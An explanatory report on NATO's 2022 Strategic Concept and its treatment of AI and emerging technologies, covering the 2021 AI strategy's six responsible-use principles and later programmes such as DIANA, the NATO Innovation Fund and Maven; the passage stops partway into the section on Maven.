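# NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept on AI and Emerging Technologies

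## What is the Strategic Concept, and what had NATO already decided about AI by 2022?

The Strategic Concept sets out the purpose and main tasks of NATO, the military alliance of 32 North American and European states, and the threats the alliance faces. Only the founding treaty of 1949 ranks above it. NATO leaders adopted the current text on 29 June 2022 at a summit in Madrid. They wrote that new technologies are changing the character of conflict, and promised to keep a military lead in these technologies and to use them responsibly.

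Neither promise was new. When leaders met in Madrid, NATO already had a strategy for emerging technologies in general and another for artificial intelligence. The AI strategy contained six principles of responsible use, which defence ministers had agreed on eight months earlier.

### How Allies write a Strategic Concept, and what force it has

NATO has issued eight of these documents since 1949, according to its *Strategic Concepts* (2022). The four from the Cold War were secret, and the military drafted them for approval by political authorities. Since 1991, the political side has led the drafting, with military advice, and NATO has published every text.

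The Allies (NATO's member states) have always adopted the Strategic Concept by consensus rather than by vote, so one government that objects to a sentence can hold up the whole document. Kozaryn (1998), in *NATO Updates Strategic Concept*, described officials going through the draft of the 1999 text word by word, knowing that a single disagreement would send them back to 16 capitals. By 2022, NATO had 30 member states.

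The Madrid text took about a year. Leaders at the Brussels summit of June 2021 asked Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, to run the process. According to NATO's *Strategic Concept*, his consultations included four seminars in Allied capitals and talks with partner countries, companies, youth organisations and civil society. Allies then negotiated the wording from his proposals, so the text records what all 30 governments could accept. A word may be missing because a government objected to it or because negotiators preferred a broader term, and readers can rarely tell which from the published document.

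The Strategic Concept is a political commitment, not a treaty, so no state breaks the law by ignoring it. Thierry Tardy, writing for the NATO Defense College, stresses that it is "not an Action Plan" and offers no menu of policy options; its purpose is to define what NATO stands for and to tell a wide audience. This may slightly understate its influence. In the preface to NATO's 2010 text, leaders wrote that it would "guide the next phase in NATO's evolution", and military planners do take direction from these documents, though indirectly. After each of the 1991, 1999 and 2010 texts, NATO's military side produced separate guidance for putting it into practice, which took about a month in 1991, almost four years after the 1999 text, and sixteen months after the 2010 text.

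### The setting of June 2022, and the text's status since

The Madrid text replaced "Active Engagement, Modern Defence", which leaders had adopted in Lisbon in November 2010. The largest change concerns Russia. In 2010 Allies still spoke of a strategic partnership with Moscow, but Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months before Madrid. The new text names Russia as the "most significant and direct threat" to Allied security, according to ANKASAM's *NATO 2026 Ankara Summit*. The 2022 text is also the first Strategic Concept to mention China.

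Leaders kept the 2010 scheme of three core tasks, with slightly altered names:

- Deterrence and defence: dissuading anyone from attacking a member, and fighting off an attack if that fails.
- Crisis prevention and management: dealing with conflicts beyond the members' own territory, as NATO did for years in Afghanistan.
- Cooperative security: partnerships with other countries, arms control and the admission of new members.

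The first of these is now central to the alliance's commitments. NATO classes innovation, along with climate change and human security, as a cross-cutting issue that affects all three core tasks, rather than making technology a core task of its own.

The 2022 text is still in force in December 2026. NATO's *Innovation and technology* (2026), a web page updated on 30 November, still cites it as the document that defines the alliance's challenges. Leaders have not publicly commissioned a successor. They would probably do so at a summit, as they did for the 2010 text at Strasbourg-Kehl in 2009 and for the 2022 text in Brussels. NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration* (2026), from the most recent summit in July 2026, neither mentions the Strategic Concept nor calls for a new one, although it repeats the Concept's description of the security environment almost word for word. *NATO After Ankara*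 (2026), an analysis by the Estonian think tank ICDS, says there will be no summit in 2027. A new Strategic Concept before 2028 therefore looks unlikely, though the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, could in principle adopt one without a summit.

Allies are, however, revising the planning documents that sit below the Strategic Concept. La Lettre's *NATO rethinks its strategic plan to tackle the Russian threat* (2026) reported in October that the 32 members would renegotiate Political Guidance 2027, which shapes military plans. A month later, the news outlet Politico described a draft that is probably part of the same round. According to Kommersant's *Politico* (2026), a Russian newspaper's summary of that report, NATO has until now expected members to be ready for a major war in Europe *and* several crisis operations elsewhere at the same time. The draft would change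 "and" to "or", with Europe taking priority. Allies hope to agree on it by February 2027, as a step towards new capability requirements in 2029. If they do, crisis management would formally remain one of the three core tasks, but members would have much less obligation to provide forces for it.

The broader talk of reform is called "NATO 3.0". Mark Rutte, Stoltenberg's successor, used the label in Berlin in September for what NATO (2026) calls the most profound transformation of the alliance since the Cold War. He was referring to European Allies and Canada taking over more of the burden from the United States, not to a rewrite of the Strategic Concept.

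### Emerging and disruptive technologies

NATO treats AI as one of several "emerging and disruptive technologies" (EDTs), its term for new technologies with large military effects. In practice, NATO defines the category with a list, which has changed over time.

In December 2019 leaders agreed on seven areas: data, AI, autonomy, quantum technologies, biotechnology and human enhancement, hypersonic technologies (for flying at more than five times the speed of sound) and space. In February 2022 defence ministers added novel materials and manufacturing, and energy and propulsion, bringing the list to the nine areas that applied when leaders met in Madrid. A year later ministers added next-generation communications networks and removed data, reasoning that work on data had by then spread through NATO's other activities.

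The list as it has stood since February 2023, which NATO's *Digital transformation* spells out, therefore runs:

- artificial intelligence
- autonomy
- quantum technologies
- biotechnology, including ways to enhance human abilities
- hypersonic systems
- space
- new materials and ways of manufacturing them
- energy and propulsion
- new communications networks, such as 5G and 6G

NATO still counted nine areas at the end of November 2026. AI and autonomy are separate entries, although a drone that finds its own way to a target would normally involve both. A NATO statement about "EDTs" therefore always includes AI, but it also includes rocket engines and gene technology, and may not be mainly about AI.

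In February 2021, defence ministers approved "Foster and Protect", the general strategy for this family of technologies. Allies would foster the development and adoption of dual-use technologies, meaning those with both civilian and military applications, to strengthen the alliance's technological edge. They would also protect themselves against hostile use of such technologies, and protect their own research and companies from interference. "Foster and Protect" was a framework for further policies on individual technologies. The AI strategy followed within the year, the quantum strategy in November 2023, and the strategy for communications networks in June 2026.

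### The AI Strategy of October 2021

Defence ministers agreed on NATO's first AI strategy on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). The full document is not public, and outsiders have only an official summary, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute pointed out. The summary gives the aims and principles in full but evidently omits other material, since NATO's 2024 revision of the strategy refers to "six Outcomes" in the original, which the summary does not list.

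Allies have four aims. They want to lead by example in developing and using AI responsibly for defence. They want to speed up the adoption of AI and make it routine, in a way that helps different countries' forces and systems work together (interoperability). They want to protect their AI technologies and their capacity to innovate. They also want to identify and guard against malicious use of AI by states and other groups.

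The strategy's summary already contains both promises of the Madrid text. NATO opens it with the opportunity to strengthen its technological edge, then places its principles of responsible use "at the forefront" of the strategy. It also gives a practical reason for having common principles, which is that they make national approaches coherent enough for interoperability. An army that relies on an ally's AI system needs some idea of how the ally tested it. On this view, responsible use is partly a means to the technological edge, but the strategy does not discuss what to do when the two conflict, for instance when thorough testing would delay a system that troops want now.

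The principles apply to all types of AI applications at every stage of a system's life, and both Allies and NATO commit to them. But they are a "baseline" that does not change existing legal obligations, and some Allies already had national principles.

### What the six principles would ask of one system

Suppose an Allied army buys software that scans video from its surveillance drones and draws a box around anything it classifies as a military vehicle. A human analyst looks at each box and decides whether to pass it on. The system is invented, and the details below are one reasonable reading of rather general language.

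*Lawfulness* requires that AI be developed and used in accordance with national and international law, including humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) and human rights law where they apply. Humanitarian law obliges forces to distinguish military targets from civilians and their property. The software may well draw a box around an ambulance parked beside a tank as well as around the tank, so the army would have to make sure that nobody treats a box as a finding that a vehicle is a lawful target. Over its own territory, the army would face other rules, such as those on privacy, which differ between Allies.

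Under *responsibility and accountability*, people must apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and human responsibility must be clear. Here that means deciding in advance who answers for a wrong flag that someone acted on, which could be the analyst, the commander who ordered the strike, or the official who approved the software for this use. That person could not shift the blame to the system. The principle does not require a human to approve every individual action, though in this example one does.

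Under the third principle, *explainability and traceability*, applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, with procedures for review and validation at NATO or national level. The analyst should be able to see what in the image led the software to draw the box, or at least its confidence level. The army should keep records of the training footage, the software version and the flags so that investigators can reconstruct a mistake months later.

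*Reliability* is the most concrete of the six. It calls for explicit, well-defined use cases, and for testing the system's safety, security and robustness within them throughout its life. A test centre can check a use case such as "finds armoured vehicles in open country, in daylight, from below 3,000 metres", but "finds vehicles" is too loose. The army would need new tests before using the software at night or over snow, and after each major update. Security testing matters too, since an enemy might paint patterns on vehicles to fool the classifier.

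*Governability* concerns control once the system is running. Operators must use it for its intended function and be able to notice unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate it when it misbehaves. For example, if an update causes the software to start drawing boxes around school buses, someone must be watching the error rate closely enough to notice, and the crew must be able to switch the software off and keep flying the drone with ordinary video.

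Finally, *bias mitigation* means taking proactive steps to minimise unintended bias in development, use and data sets. Elsewhere in the summary NATO mentions gender, ethnicity and personal attributes, but software that identifies vehicles can also be biased against a group of civilians. If most of the training footage came from a war in which fighters drove pick-up trucks, the software may flag pick-ups everywhere, and in a region where farmers drive them, the errors would fall on the farmers. The army would need footage from the places where it plans to operate, and separate error rates for different kinds of civilian vehicle.

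In addition to the principles, the strategy has NATO carry out "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI. That sentence names only NATO, and the summary contains no similar duty for a national army buying its own software, as in this example.

The principles use the word "appropriate" to qualify the care that people must take, how understandable a system must be and how humans and machines interact, but Allies did not specify what level is appropriate. They gave no figure for an acceptable error rate and banned no type of system. Two armies could apply the six principles to the same drone software in good faith and reach opposite decisions about fielding it. Under the strategy, more detailed work was to follow, with test centres developing best practices under DIANA, a planned NATO accelerator for defence start-ups. Little of this existed when leaders adopted the Strategic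 Concept at the Madrid summit, and ministers did not set up the board that would turn the principles into practical standards until October 2022, four months later.

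## What does the 2022 text say about emerging technologies, and where does AI fit?

The term "artificial intelligence" does not appear in the preface or the 49 paragraphs that leaders adopted in Madrid. AI is covered only as part of the broader category of emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs), which NATO (2022) mentions three times, in paragraphs 17, 24 and 43. In paragraph 17, Allies describe how these technologies are changing conflict, and in paragraph 24 they promise a response. The two paragraphs total fewer than 120 words, so small choices of wording matter.

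### Why a category, and not AI by name

Allies could easily have named AI, since they already had a strategy for it and an outside example to follow. The Alphen Group's *The TAG NATO Shadow Strategic Concept 2022* (2022), a model text that a network of security experts finished in January, put AI first among the technologies that authoritarian states seek to dominate, ahead of hypersonic missiles, autonomous drones and quantum computing. Shortly before the summit, Julianne Smith, the US ambassador to NATO, promised a "heavier emphasis" on EDTs, according to DefenseScoop's *Emerging tech to have prominent role in NATO's new strategic concept*, but she did not say which ones.

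The most likely explanation is the document's lifespan. Strategic Concepts last roughly a decade, so drafters have to plan for more than current circumstances, as The Simons Foundation's *Updating NATO's Strategic Concept* (2022) pointed out. Lists of technologies go out of date sooner than that. In paragraph 14 of the 2010 text, NATO named laser weapons, electronic warfare and technologies that impede access to space. Electronic warfare and space were good choices, but AI and cheap drones were missing. If Allies had copied the nine technology areas they had in June 2022 into the Madrid text, the list would have been out of date within eight months. Paragraph 17 already covered ChatGPT when OpenAI released it in November 2022, so the Strategic Concept did not have to be amended.

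The need for consensus probably played a part too, since 30 governments will agree on a category more easily than on which technologies in it matter most. Before the summit, the Elcano Royal Institute (2022) had asked NATO to rank EDTs as critical, significant, limited-impact or peripheral, and to estimate what each would contribute in the short, medium and long term. The Strategic Concept does neither.

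A government that spent more on hypersonic missiles and nothing on AI would still be keeping the promise to invest in emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs).

### Paragraph 17: what Allies claim about technology

Paragraph 17 is in the section on the strategic environment, which mostly lists threats. Allies open the paragraph by saying that emerging and disruptive technologies (EDTs) bring "both opportunities and risks". The Strategic Concept describes nothing else in that section as bringing opportunities, but it does not say what the opportunities are or which technologies carry the risks.

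The Strategic Concept also says that EDTs are "altering the character of conflict". Military theorists distinguish the character of war from its nature, usually citing the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz. The nature of war is what all wars have in common: organised violence for political ends, between opponents who react to each other and never know enough. Its character is how people fight in a given period, including their weapons, tactics and tempo. A drone that films a trench and guides artillery onto it within minutes changes the character of war but not its nature, because the soldiers in the trench are still there for a political reason and still cannot be sure what the enemy will do next.

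"Character" is therefore the cautious choice. AI might arguably change the nature of war too, if machines took over decisions that fear, fatigue and political judgment now shape, but Allies did not claim this. They do use the stronger word, "nature", in paragraph 28, where they write that any use of nuclear weapons against NATO "would fundamentally alter the nature of a conflict". Here "a conflict" suggests a particular war that would become a different kind of war once it turned nuclear, so the two passages probably don't rank nuclear weapons above AI.

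The Strategic Concept also describes emerging and disruptive technologies as gaining strategic importance and "becoming key arenas of global competition". On this view, states compete over these technologies in peacetime as well as using them in war. Paragraph 17 does not name a competitor, but in paragraph 13 Allies accuse China of seeking to control key technological and industrial sectors, strategic materials and supply chains.

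The last sentence makes the strongest claim, that "Technological primacy increasingly influences success on the battlefield." Primacy means being ahead, so an adversary's progress counts as a loss even if Allied technology has not got any worse. The claim is still limited, because technology can influence success without deciding it. The war in Ukraine supported this limited claim. Hall and Sandeman (2022), in *NATO's 2022 Strategic Concept*, a paper for the London School of Economics, concluded from the fighting that precision was essential and that big platforms were becoming obsolete faster. But they also stressed logistics, reserves, morale and the supply of ammunition, which both sides were using up far faster than industry could replace it.

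Allies repeated the paragraph's description of EDTs almost word for word in their communiqué from the Vilnius summit a year later (IE University, 2023).

### Paragraph 24: what Allies promise

Paragraph 24 falls under the core task of deterrence and defence, although innovation is meant to cut across all three core tasks. Besides routine points on cyber defences and the command structure, it contains seven promises that bear on AI. Allies set no dates or amounts for any of them, so the last column of the table gives a judgment about what outsiders could later verify.

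| Promise | What would count as keeping it | Could outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up digital transformation | Shared networks, cloud services and usable data arriving sooner than planned | Hardly, without a published starting point |
| Increase investment in EDTs | Higher spending than in 2022 | Partly, if governments publish comparable figures |
| Adopt and integrate new technologies | Systems in regular service, beyond trials | Partly, system by system, though some are secret |
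| Cooperate with the private sector | Contracts, funds and joint testing | Yes, but one contract would be enough |
| Protect innovation ecosystems | Fewer stolen designs and hostile takeovers | Hardly, since successful protection leaves little trace |
| Shape standards | Standards bodies adopting Allied proposals | Yes, where the standards are public |
| Commit to principles of responsible use | Agreed principles for each technology | Yes for the agreement, no for conduct under it |

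The investment is meant "to retain our interoperability and military edge", and this is the hardest part to verify. An edge is relative to adversaries who hide their best systems, so only a war would show whether Allies have one. Allies also seem unsure how much of an edge they have. "Retain" in paragraph 24 implies that it exists and is at risk, while in paragraph 5 they promise to "enhance" it. Outside experts were blunter. HCSS (2022), a Dutch think tank, wrote of "maintaining – or attaining" an edge after decades of budget cuts had left Western armed forces poor at innovation, and The Alphen Group wanted NATO to regain the edge where it had lost it.

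Marrone (2022), in *NATO's New Strategic Concept*, explained why interoperability appears in the same phrase. American innovation moves fast, while Europeans lag because they divide their efforts among many national programmes. If that gap grows, allied armies may be unable to work together. For Europeans, Marrone argued, the phrase therefore means coordinating what their industries develop. It also means that the edge is collective, so an American lead that left European forces unable to work with American ones would only half satisfy paragraph 24.

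An innovation ecosystem is the mix of universities, start-ups, investors and suppliers that produces new technology. In a draft report for the NATO Parliamentary Assembly, a body of legislators from member states, Ghani (2022) wrote that Allies wanted to protect this ecosystem from economic and scientific espionage, above all by China and Russia, and from shortages of the critical resources that emerging and disruptive technologies require. Ghani added that rivals' attempts to contest norms and standards also needed urgent attention. AI standards might cover how to label data or test a classifier, and whoever writes them can favour their own companies and their own idea of adequate testing.

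Allies could have included measures of progress in the Strategic Concept. While they were drafting it, NATO's advisory group on EDTs was preparing a report, published by NATO (2022), that set out to suggest metrics of success for the planned accelerator, the innovation fund and a policy on skilled staff. The Concept includes none of them. It comes closest to a numerical target in paragraph 48, where Allies promise to meet the Defence Investment Pledge. Under that pledge, they aim to spend 2% of GDP on defence and 20% of their defence budgets on procurement, but the text does not repeat these figures. Paul Gebhard criticised this vagueness in the Atlantic Council's *Scowcroft Strategy Scorecard*. A country could also meet the 20% target by buying conventional equipment such as tanks, without investing in emerging technologies.

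At the end of paragraph 24, Allies say they will "commit to principles of responsible use that reflect our democratic values and human rights", but they do not list the principles. They had already agreed on six for AI, so the new elements were the extension to emerging technologies as a whole and the higher rank of the document. Lawfulness is the first of the six AI principles, yet paragraph 24 does not tell readers that the use of AI in war is subject to international law. In the next paragraph, on cyberspace and space, Allies do recognise that international law applies. The omission changes no legal duty, since the law of armed conflict applies whether or not a political text mentions it.

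### The shorter mentions

The 2022 Strategic Concept first mentions the technological edge in paragraph 5, among the alliance's purposes and principles. Allies pair it with resilience and call efforts on both "critical" to the core tasks. Responsible use is not mentioned as prominently anywhere in the text.

Several other passages concern opponents' use of technology. Terrorist organisations have invested in new technologies to improve their "reach and lethality" (paragraph 10). Hostile actors steal intellectual property through cyberspace (paragraph 15). Strategic competitors are investing in technologies that could restrict Allied access to space, damage Allied space systems and target civilian and military infrastructure (paragraph 16). Any of these activities could involve AI, but they could also rely on technologies without it, such as basic rockets or commercial drones.

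The remaining two passages are about partners. In paragraph 43, Allies list EDTs, alongside climate change and human security, among the subjects on which NATO and the European Union should cooperate more. In paragraph 44, they promise to work with like-minded countries to protect the "systems, standards and technologies" on which the international order and their own values depend. This adds a political aim to the work on standards in paragraph 24, because Allies want countries outside NATO to prefer their rules to those of authoritarian states.

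### What Allies left out

The Strategic Concept does not mention autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. It also contains no statement about human control over the use of force. Governments had already been discussing autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014.

AI arms control would have fit naturally in the passages on arms control. In paragraph 18 Allies complain that the arms control system is eroding, and discuss Russian violations, chemical weapons, and the nuclear programmes of Iran, North Korea and China. In paragraph 32 they promise to pursue "all elements of strategic risk reduction", including confidence-building and crisis management tools. This could cover AI, for example through an understanding to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, but Allies give no hint that they had this in mind. Marrone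 noted that they had moved arms control from cooperative security, where it stood in 2010, to deterrence and defence. Davis (2022), in *Summit prepares ground for 'NATOisation of Europe'*, a critical analysis for NATO Watch, called nuclear arms control an afterthought in NATO's thinking and found no new ideas for strengthening it. Even nuclear arms control, the oldest branch, got little attention in the middle of a European war, so it is not very surprising that AI arms control got none.

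In paragraph 39, Allies call protecting civilians and mitigating harm to them central to crisis management, but they do not connect this to the technologies their forces will use.

In paragraph 25, by contrast, allies write that cyber attacks, singly or cumulatively, or hostile operations in space "could reach the level of armed attack" and lead them to invoke Article 5, the clause of the founding treaty under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. In paragraph 27 they say the same of hybrid operations, which combine means such as sabotage and disinformation. Allies had already said much of this at earlier summits, but Marrone considered its inclusion in the Concept extremely important because it gave NATO's staff and armed forces a more stable mandate to prepare.

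The text sets no such threshold for AI. NATO recognised cyberspace in 2016 and space in 2019 as operational domains, where its forces fight, but AI is a tool that works in all domains, so the omission matters less than it may seem. Paragraph 25 covers a cyber attack on a power grid if an AI system runs it, and an AI-guided missile strike on an airbase would need no special clause. The missing threshold does leave open how Allies would treat an attack that a state's AI system carried out without orders, or one that its government credibly described as a malfunction. They would have to decide case by case, as they would with a cyber attack, because the word "could" in paragraph 25 makes no response automatic.

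### Compared with 2010 and with the Madrid Summit Declaration

The word "technology" appears only four times in the 2010 text, by the Elcano Royal Institute's count, but NATO's attitude to technology changed more than the number of mentions. In paragraph 19 of the 2010 text, NATO promised to be "at the front edge in assessing the security impact of emerging technologies" and to consider potential threats in military planning. By 2022, Allies wanted an edge in the technology itself and promised to invest, adopt and set standards. The 2022 text also covers responsible use, which the 2010 technology passages do not. Rules for responsible use would have mattered less in 2010, when NATO's stated aim was mainly to assess technology that others were building.

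NATO leaders issued the *Madrid Summit Declaration* (2022) on 29 June 2022, the same day as the Strategic Concept. Two of its 22 short paragraphs touch on EDTs. Paragraph 6 lists the "malicious use" of such technologies among the threats leaders face. In paragraph 11, leaders establish a defence innovation accelerator and launch a multinational innovation fund "to bolster our technological edge". These two institutions support the edge that leaders promised in the Strategic Concept, but the declaration creates none for responsible use, which it does not mention.

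The declaration does not mention AI either, but people at the summit discussed it. Jens Stoltenberg told reporters that the 1 billion euro fund would back start-ups working on technologies such as AI, according to DefenseScoop's *NATO unveils new Strategic Concept, pledges support for new 'defense innovation accelerator'* (2022). Davis reproduced the fund's list of priority technologies, which begins with AI. The Strategic Concept's use of a general term therefore does not show that Allies thought AI unimportant.

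### How analysts received it in 2022

The NATO Parliamentary Assembly's *2022 NATO Strategic Concept & Assembly Recommendations* (2022) was the most favorable response. The Assembly had urged leaders to invest in innovation and adopt principles of responsible use, and in September it reported that they had done both. It was judging the text against its own recommendations, so its approval mainly shows that Allied legislators and governments wanted similar things. Leah Scheunemann, one of five reviewers for the Atlantic Council, also approved of the text's attention to technological innovation, and argued that nobody should expect measurable goals from a top-level document.

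Two of Scheunemann's fellow reviewers wanted the document to say more about technology. Anca Agachi thought Allies had missed an opportunity to say what they hoped to gain from the technological revolution in the medium and long term. Christopher Harper liked the document better than expected, but would have put more emphasis on the rapid development and use of new technology, especially to support commanders' decisions. He said the alliance has the technology and the brains, and blamed bureaucracy and risk-aversion for holding it back.

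Hall and Sandeman objected more broadly that Allies had set no priorities among their promises and no order for carrying them out. They cited a count of 71 sentences or clauses with "we will" from RUSI's *New Concepts but Old Problems* (2022), which likewise held that the real work lay in turning the rhetoric into action. This criticism seems fair for paragraph 24, even though a Strategic Concept is not an action plan. Allies could still have named two or three technologies to put first, or set a target like The Alphen Group's, under which European Allies would double their investment in research and technology by 2030.

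All of these critics wanted NATO to move faster or be more specific about capability. None of the Atlantic Council's reviewers discussed responsible use. Even Davis, who opposed much of what leaders had agreed, wrote about nuclear weapons rather than autonomous ones.

### Do the two promises conflict in the text?

In paragraph 24, Allies present investing more in AI and committing to principles for its use as parts of one programme. The two are compatible, and common standards for testing AI, for instance, would serve both.

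But a conflict can arise in practice, because Allies want primacy, which depends on what their rivals do. In paragraph 7 they say that authoritarian rivals are building up their arsenals with "little transparency or regard for international norms". If a rival fields an AI system after two months of testing and Allied principles call for a year, Allies who keep to the principles may lose some of their edge, at least for a while. The AI strategy had left such cases open, and Allies gave no rule for them in Madrid either. They joined adopting new technologies and the principles of responsible use with "and", rather than writing that they would adopt the technologies "in accordance with" the principles, which would have made the principles a condition.

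The rest of the document gives more weight to keeping a technological edge than to responsible use. Allies name the edge as a purpose in paragraph 5, argue for it in paragraph 17 and promise to fund it in paragraph 24. Responsible use gets half a sentence, with no argument for why it matters in war. An official choosing between speed and caution with only the Strategic Concept as a guide would find more support for speed.

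## How did the promise of a technological edge become AI programmes?

Most of NATO's work on AI since the Madrid summit has served the first promise, to keep a technological edge. Allies wrote digital strategies, funded start-ups and bought AI systems for NATO's headquarters. The main digital strategies cite the Strategic Concept, but the funding and purchases are less directly connected to it. Leaders had agreed to create both of NATO's investment schemes a year before they adopted the Concept.

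| Date | Step | Relation to the 2022 text |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Leaders agree to create DIANA, an accelerator for start-ups, and a venture capital fund | Already under way |
| October 2022 | Digital Transformation Vision | Follows up the promise to speed up digital transformation |
| June 2023 | Digital Transformation Implementation Strategy | Cites it |
| June 2025 | Rapid Adoption Action Plan | Echoes the promise to adopt new technologies |
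| January 2026 | Alliance Digital Strategy | Cites it and restates paragraph 24 |
| June 2026 | Maven Smart System NATO reaches full technical operational capability | Echoes the promise to adopt new technologies |
| July 2026 | Innovation Scale-Up Package | Echoes the phrase "technological edge" |
| July 2026 | Ankara Summit Declaration | Echoes the promise of an edge, and names AI |
| November 2026 | OpenAI announces NATO's access to its cybersecurity models | Echoes the promise to work with companies |

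### Digital transformation

AI systems need data in a common format, networks to carry it and computers to process it. NATO calls providing these "digital transformation". In paragraph 24, Allies promised to speed this work up, so it had evidently begun before the Madrid summit. They approved NATO's first vision for it four months after the summit, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation's *TIDE Sprint Spotlights NATO's Vision for Digital Transformation* (2022). The Vision set general aims, such as coordinating operations across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace.

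In June 2023, defence ministers approved the more detailed Implementation Strategy, which NATO describes as a roadmap to 2030. The strategy opens with the Strategic Concept's call for a stronger technological edge and has 54 lines of effort. NATO's Allied Command Transformation, the headquarters that prepares the alliance for future wars, leads or supports 36 of them.

Two of its projects matter most for AI. The "Digital Backbone" is a set of linked networks and cloud services that would connect sensors, weapons and decision-makers across the alliance. The "Alliance Data Sharing Ecosystem" would let Allies, NATO bodies and, where appropriate, companies and researchers share labelled data. In NATO's published text, Allies call cooperation on training data "vital" to their AI ambitions. For instance, an army whose drone software was trained only on summer footage could retrain it on an ally's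 footage of vehicles in snow.

The Alliance Digital Strategy of January 2026 extends these plans to 2035. In it, Allies cite the 2022 text and restate the priorities of paragraph 24, with some changes. In Madrid they had promised to shape standards, but in 2026 they write of implementing agreed standards on time, a narrower and more practical task. The restated list omits investment in emerging technologies, though Allies refer separately to the higher defence spending they promised at The Hague in 2025.

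The new strategy is also much more direct about AI. NATO is to promote and accelerate the "wide use" of AI in the alliance's digital services, "with consideration for" the principles of responsible use. Allies single out AI that runs close to the fighting, where it could help troops understand their surroundings and keep working when communications fail. They also name some measures of progress, which the Strategic Concept lacked, including the gain in operational effectiveness from adopting AI. That gain would be useful to know but hard to measure, because a headquarters that gets new software usually also gets new staff, training and procedures.

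### Whom the digital rules bind

The Alliance Digital Strategy places a stronger duty on NATO's own bodies than on its member states. NATO's headquarters, commands and agencies "shall strive" to achieve the objectives and apply the strategy's principles, which requires them only to try. Member states are "advised and strongly encouraged" to follow the strategy in their national work, where appropriate.

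The advice becomes mandatory for member states when they join the federated networks that NATO sets up for political and military consultation and for its operations. In a federated network, each country keeps its own systems and connects them to the others under common rules. At home, for example, an Ally may build an AI system for managing ammunition that stores data in a format nobody else can read. If the Ally sends a brigade to a NATO-led operation and wants to connect the system to the shared network, it has to follow the advice. National systems used by forces under NATO's supreme commander must also meet agreed interoperability standards.

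The strategy therefore has the most influence over how national systems connect. It gives NATO a fairly strong say in how an Ally's AI exchanges data with other Allies' systems, but almost no say in whether that Ally buys AI at all.

### Investment: DIANA and the NATO Innovation Fund

DIANA, the Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic, looks for companies whose products could have both civilian and military uses. NATO leaders agreed at the June 2021 Brussels summit to launch it. Foreign ministers endorsed its charter in April 2022, two months before the Madrid summit. Every Ally has a seat on its board.

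NATO's *Defence Innovation Accelerator for the North Atlantic (DIANA)* (2025) explains how the accelerator works. DIANA publishes a set of defence problems, and companies compete to solve them. The winners receive grants without giving up shares, and get access to mentors, investors and military users. Accelerator sites teach them how to sell to civilian and military customers, and they can try their products at DIANA's test centres.

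DIANA set ten challenges for its 2026 programme. None has AI in its title, but "Autonomy and Unmanned Systems" and "Data Assisted Decision Making" both depend heavily on it. DIANA accepted 150 companies, up from 73 the year before, and offered each a grant of €100,000 for the first six months, according to Science|Business' *Innovators hope Nato's Diana scheme will open doors*.

DIANA received over 3,600 proposals for those 150 places, and NATO DIANA (2026) announced in September that 15 of the selected companies would advance to a stage meant to get their products into military use, with €300,000 each. Grants for the whole 2026 cohort come to about €19.5 million, whereas European Allies and Canada raised their core defence spending by more than $139 billion in 2025. DIANA can find promising companies on its budget, but armed forces have to place the orders. The 15 companies are already working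 with militaries and defence firms, which is encouraging but falls short of having a product in regular service.

The NATO Innovation Fund, by contrast, buys shares in companies. According to NATO (2022), 22 Allies launched the Fund the day after they adopted the Strategic Concept, with 1 billion euros to invest over 15 years. It can initially invest up to 15 million euros in a company, and it also invests in other venture funds.

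NATO has no money in the NATO Innovation Fund and no part in its decisions, as the Fund explains in *Investing €1 billion+ to secure the future*. The participating governments supply the capital, and the Fund's managers invest it independently. NATO therefore cannot tell the Fund to back a particular AI project that NATO commanders want.

Canada became the 25th participant in the NATO Innovation Fund, and the first from North America, on 21 November 2026, according to the Department of National Defence's *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* (Dina, 2026) reports that Canada's contribution of €64.59 million took total commitments past €1.1 billion. Seven Allies remain outside the Fund, including the United States and France. Companies must have their headquarters in a participating country to receive direct investment,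 so the Fund cannot invest directly in an American AI laboratory or France's Mistral.

The Fund's first four direct investments included Fractile, a London company designing chips to run large language models faster, according to Verdict. Tech.eu's *NATO Innovation Fund (NIF)* (2026) lists nine European companies and ten funding rounds up to November 2026, with robotics the most common sector. The list is probably incomplete, since it includes only two rounds for 2024, when the Fund began investing. The rounds raised €365 million in all, including other investors' money. It is too early to judge a 15-year fund by its returns, and good returns would not show that any army had adopted the technology.

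### Adoption: from prototypes to orders

A start-up can win a grant, pass a military trial and still go bankrupt while waiting for a contract. NATO leaders tried to shorten the wait with the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which they endorsed at The Hague in June 2025. Under the plan, Allies aim to bring new technological products into their forces within 24 months. NATO also says they should commit resources and accept risk, which in practice means buying some products that perform worse than expected.

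NATO says the time limit applies "in general", and a later footnote allows it to vary with the product's type and maturity. A finished data-analysis program might take a few months, while a new autonomous aircraft could take much longer without breaking the commitment.

At the Ankara summit in July 2026, leaders endorsed the Innovation Scale-Up Package, aimed at companies that have a working product but cannot make enough of it. NATO lists three kinds of help:

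- On demand, Allies will link trials to contracts they have identified in advance, so that a successful test can lead quickly to an order.
- On finance, they call on banks, pension funds and other investors to put a significantly larger share of their capital into defence technology over three years.
- On production, the "NATO Engine" matches companies that lack factories with manufacturers that have spare capacity. A pilot began in July, starting with fields such as 3D printing.

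Like the Strategic Concept, the Scale-Up Package uses the phrase "technological edge" and refers to the changing character of warfare, but it mentions neither the Concept nor AI. With the package, NATO also published a list of what it most wants from innovators: stronger large land formations, air and missile defence, deep strike, medical evacuation and logistics. AI could contribute to all five. NATO is asking for military results and letting companies choose the technology, which seems sensible but makes spending on AI even harder to track.

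### Maven Smart System NATO

Maven, supplied by the American software company Palantir, is the clearest example of an AI system that NATO itself has adopted. It connects the alliance's command and control systems, which headquarters use to follow events and direct forces, so that staff can work with information from many sources in one place. NATO's Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), which buys and runs much of the alliance's IT, completed the purchase in March 2025, about six months after NATO set out its requirements.

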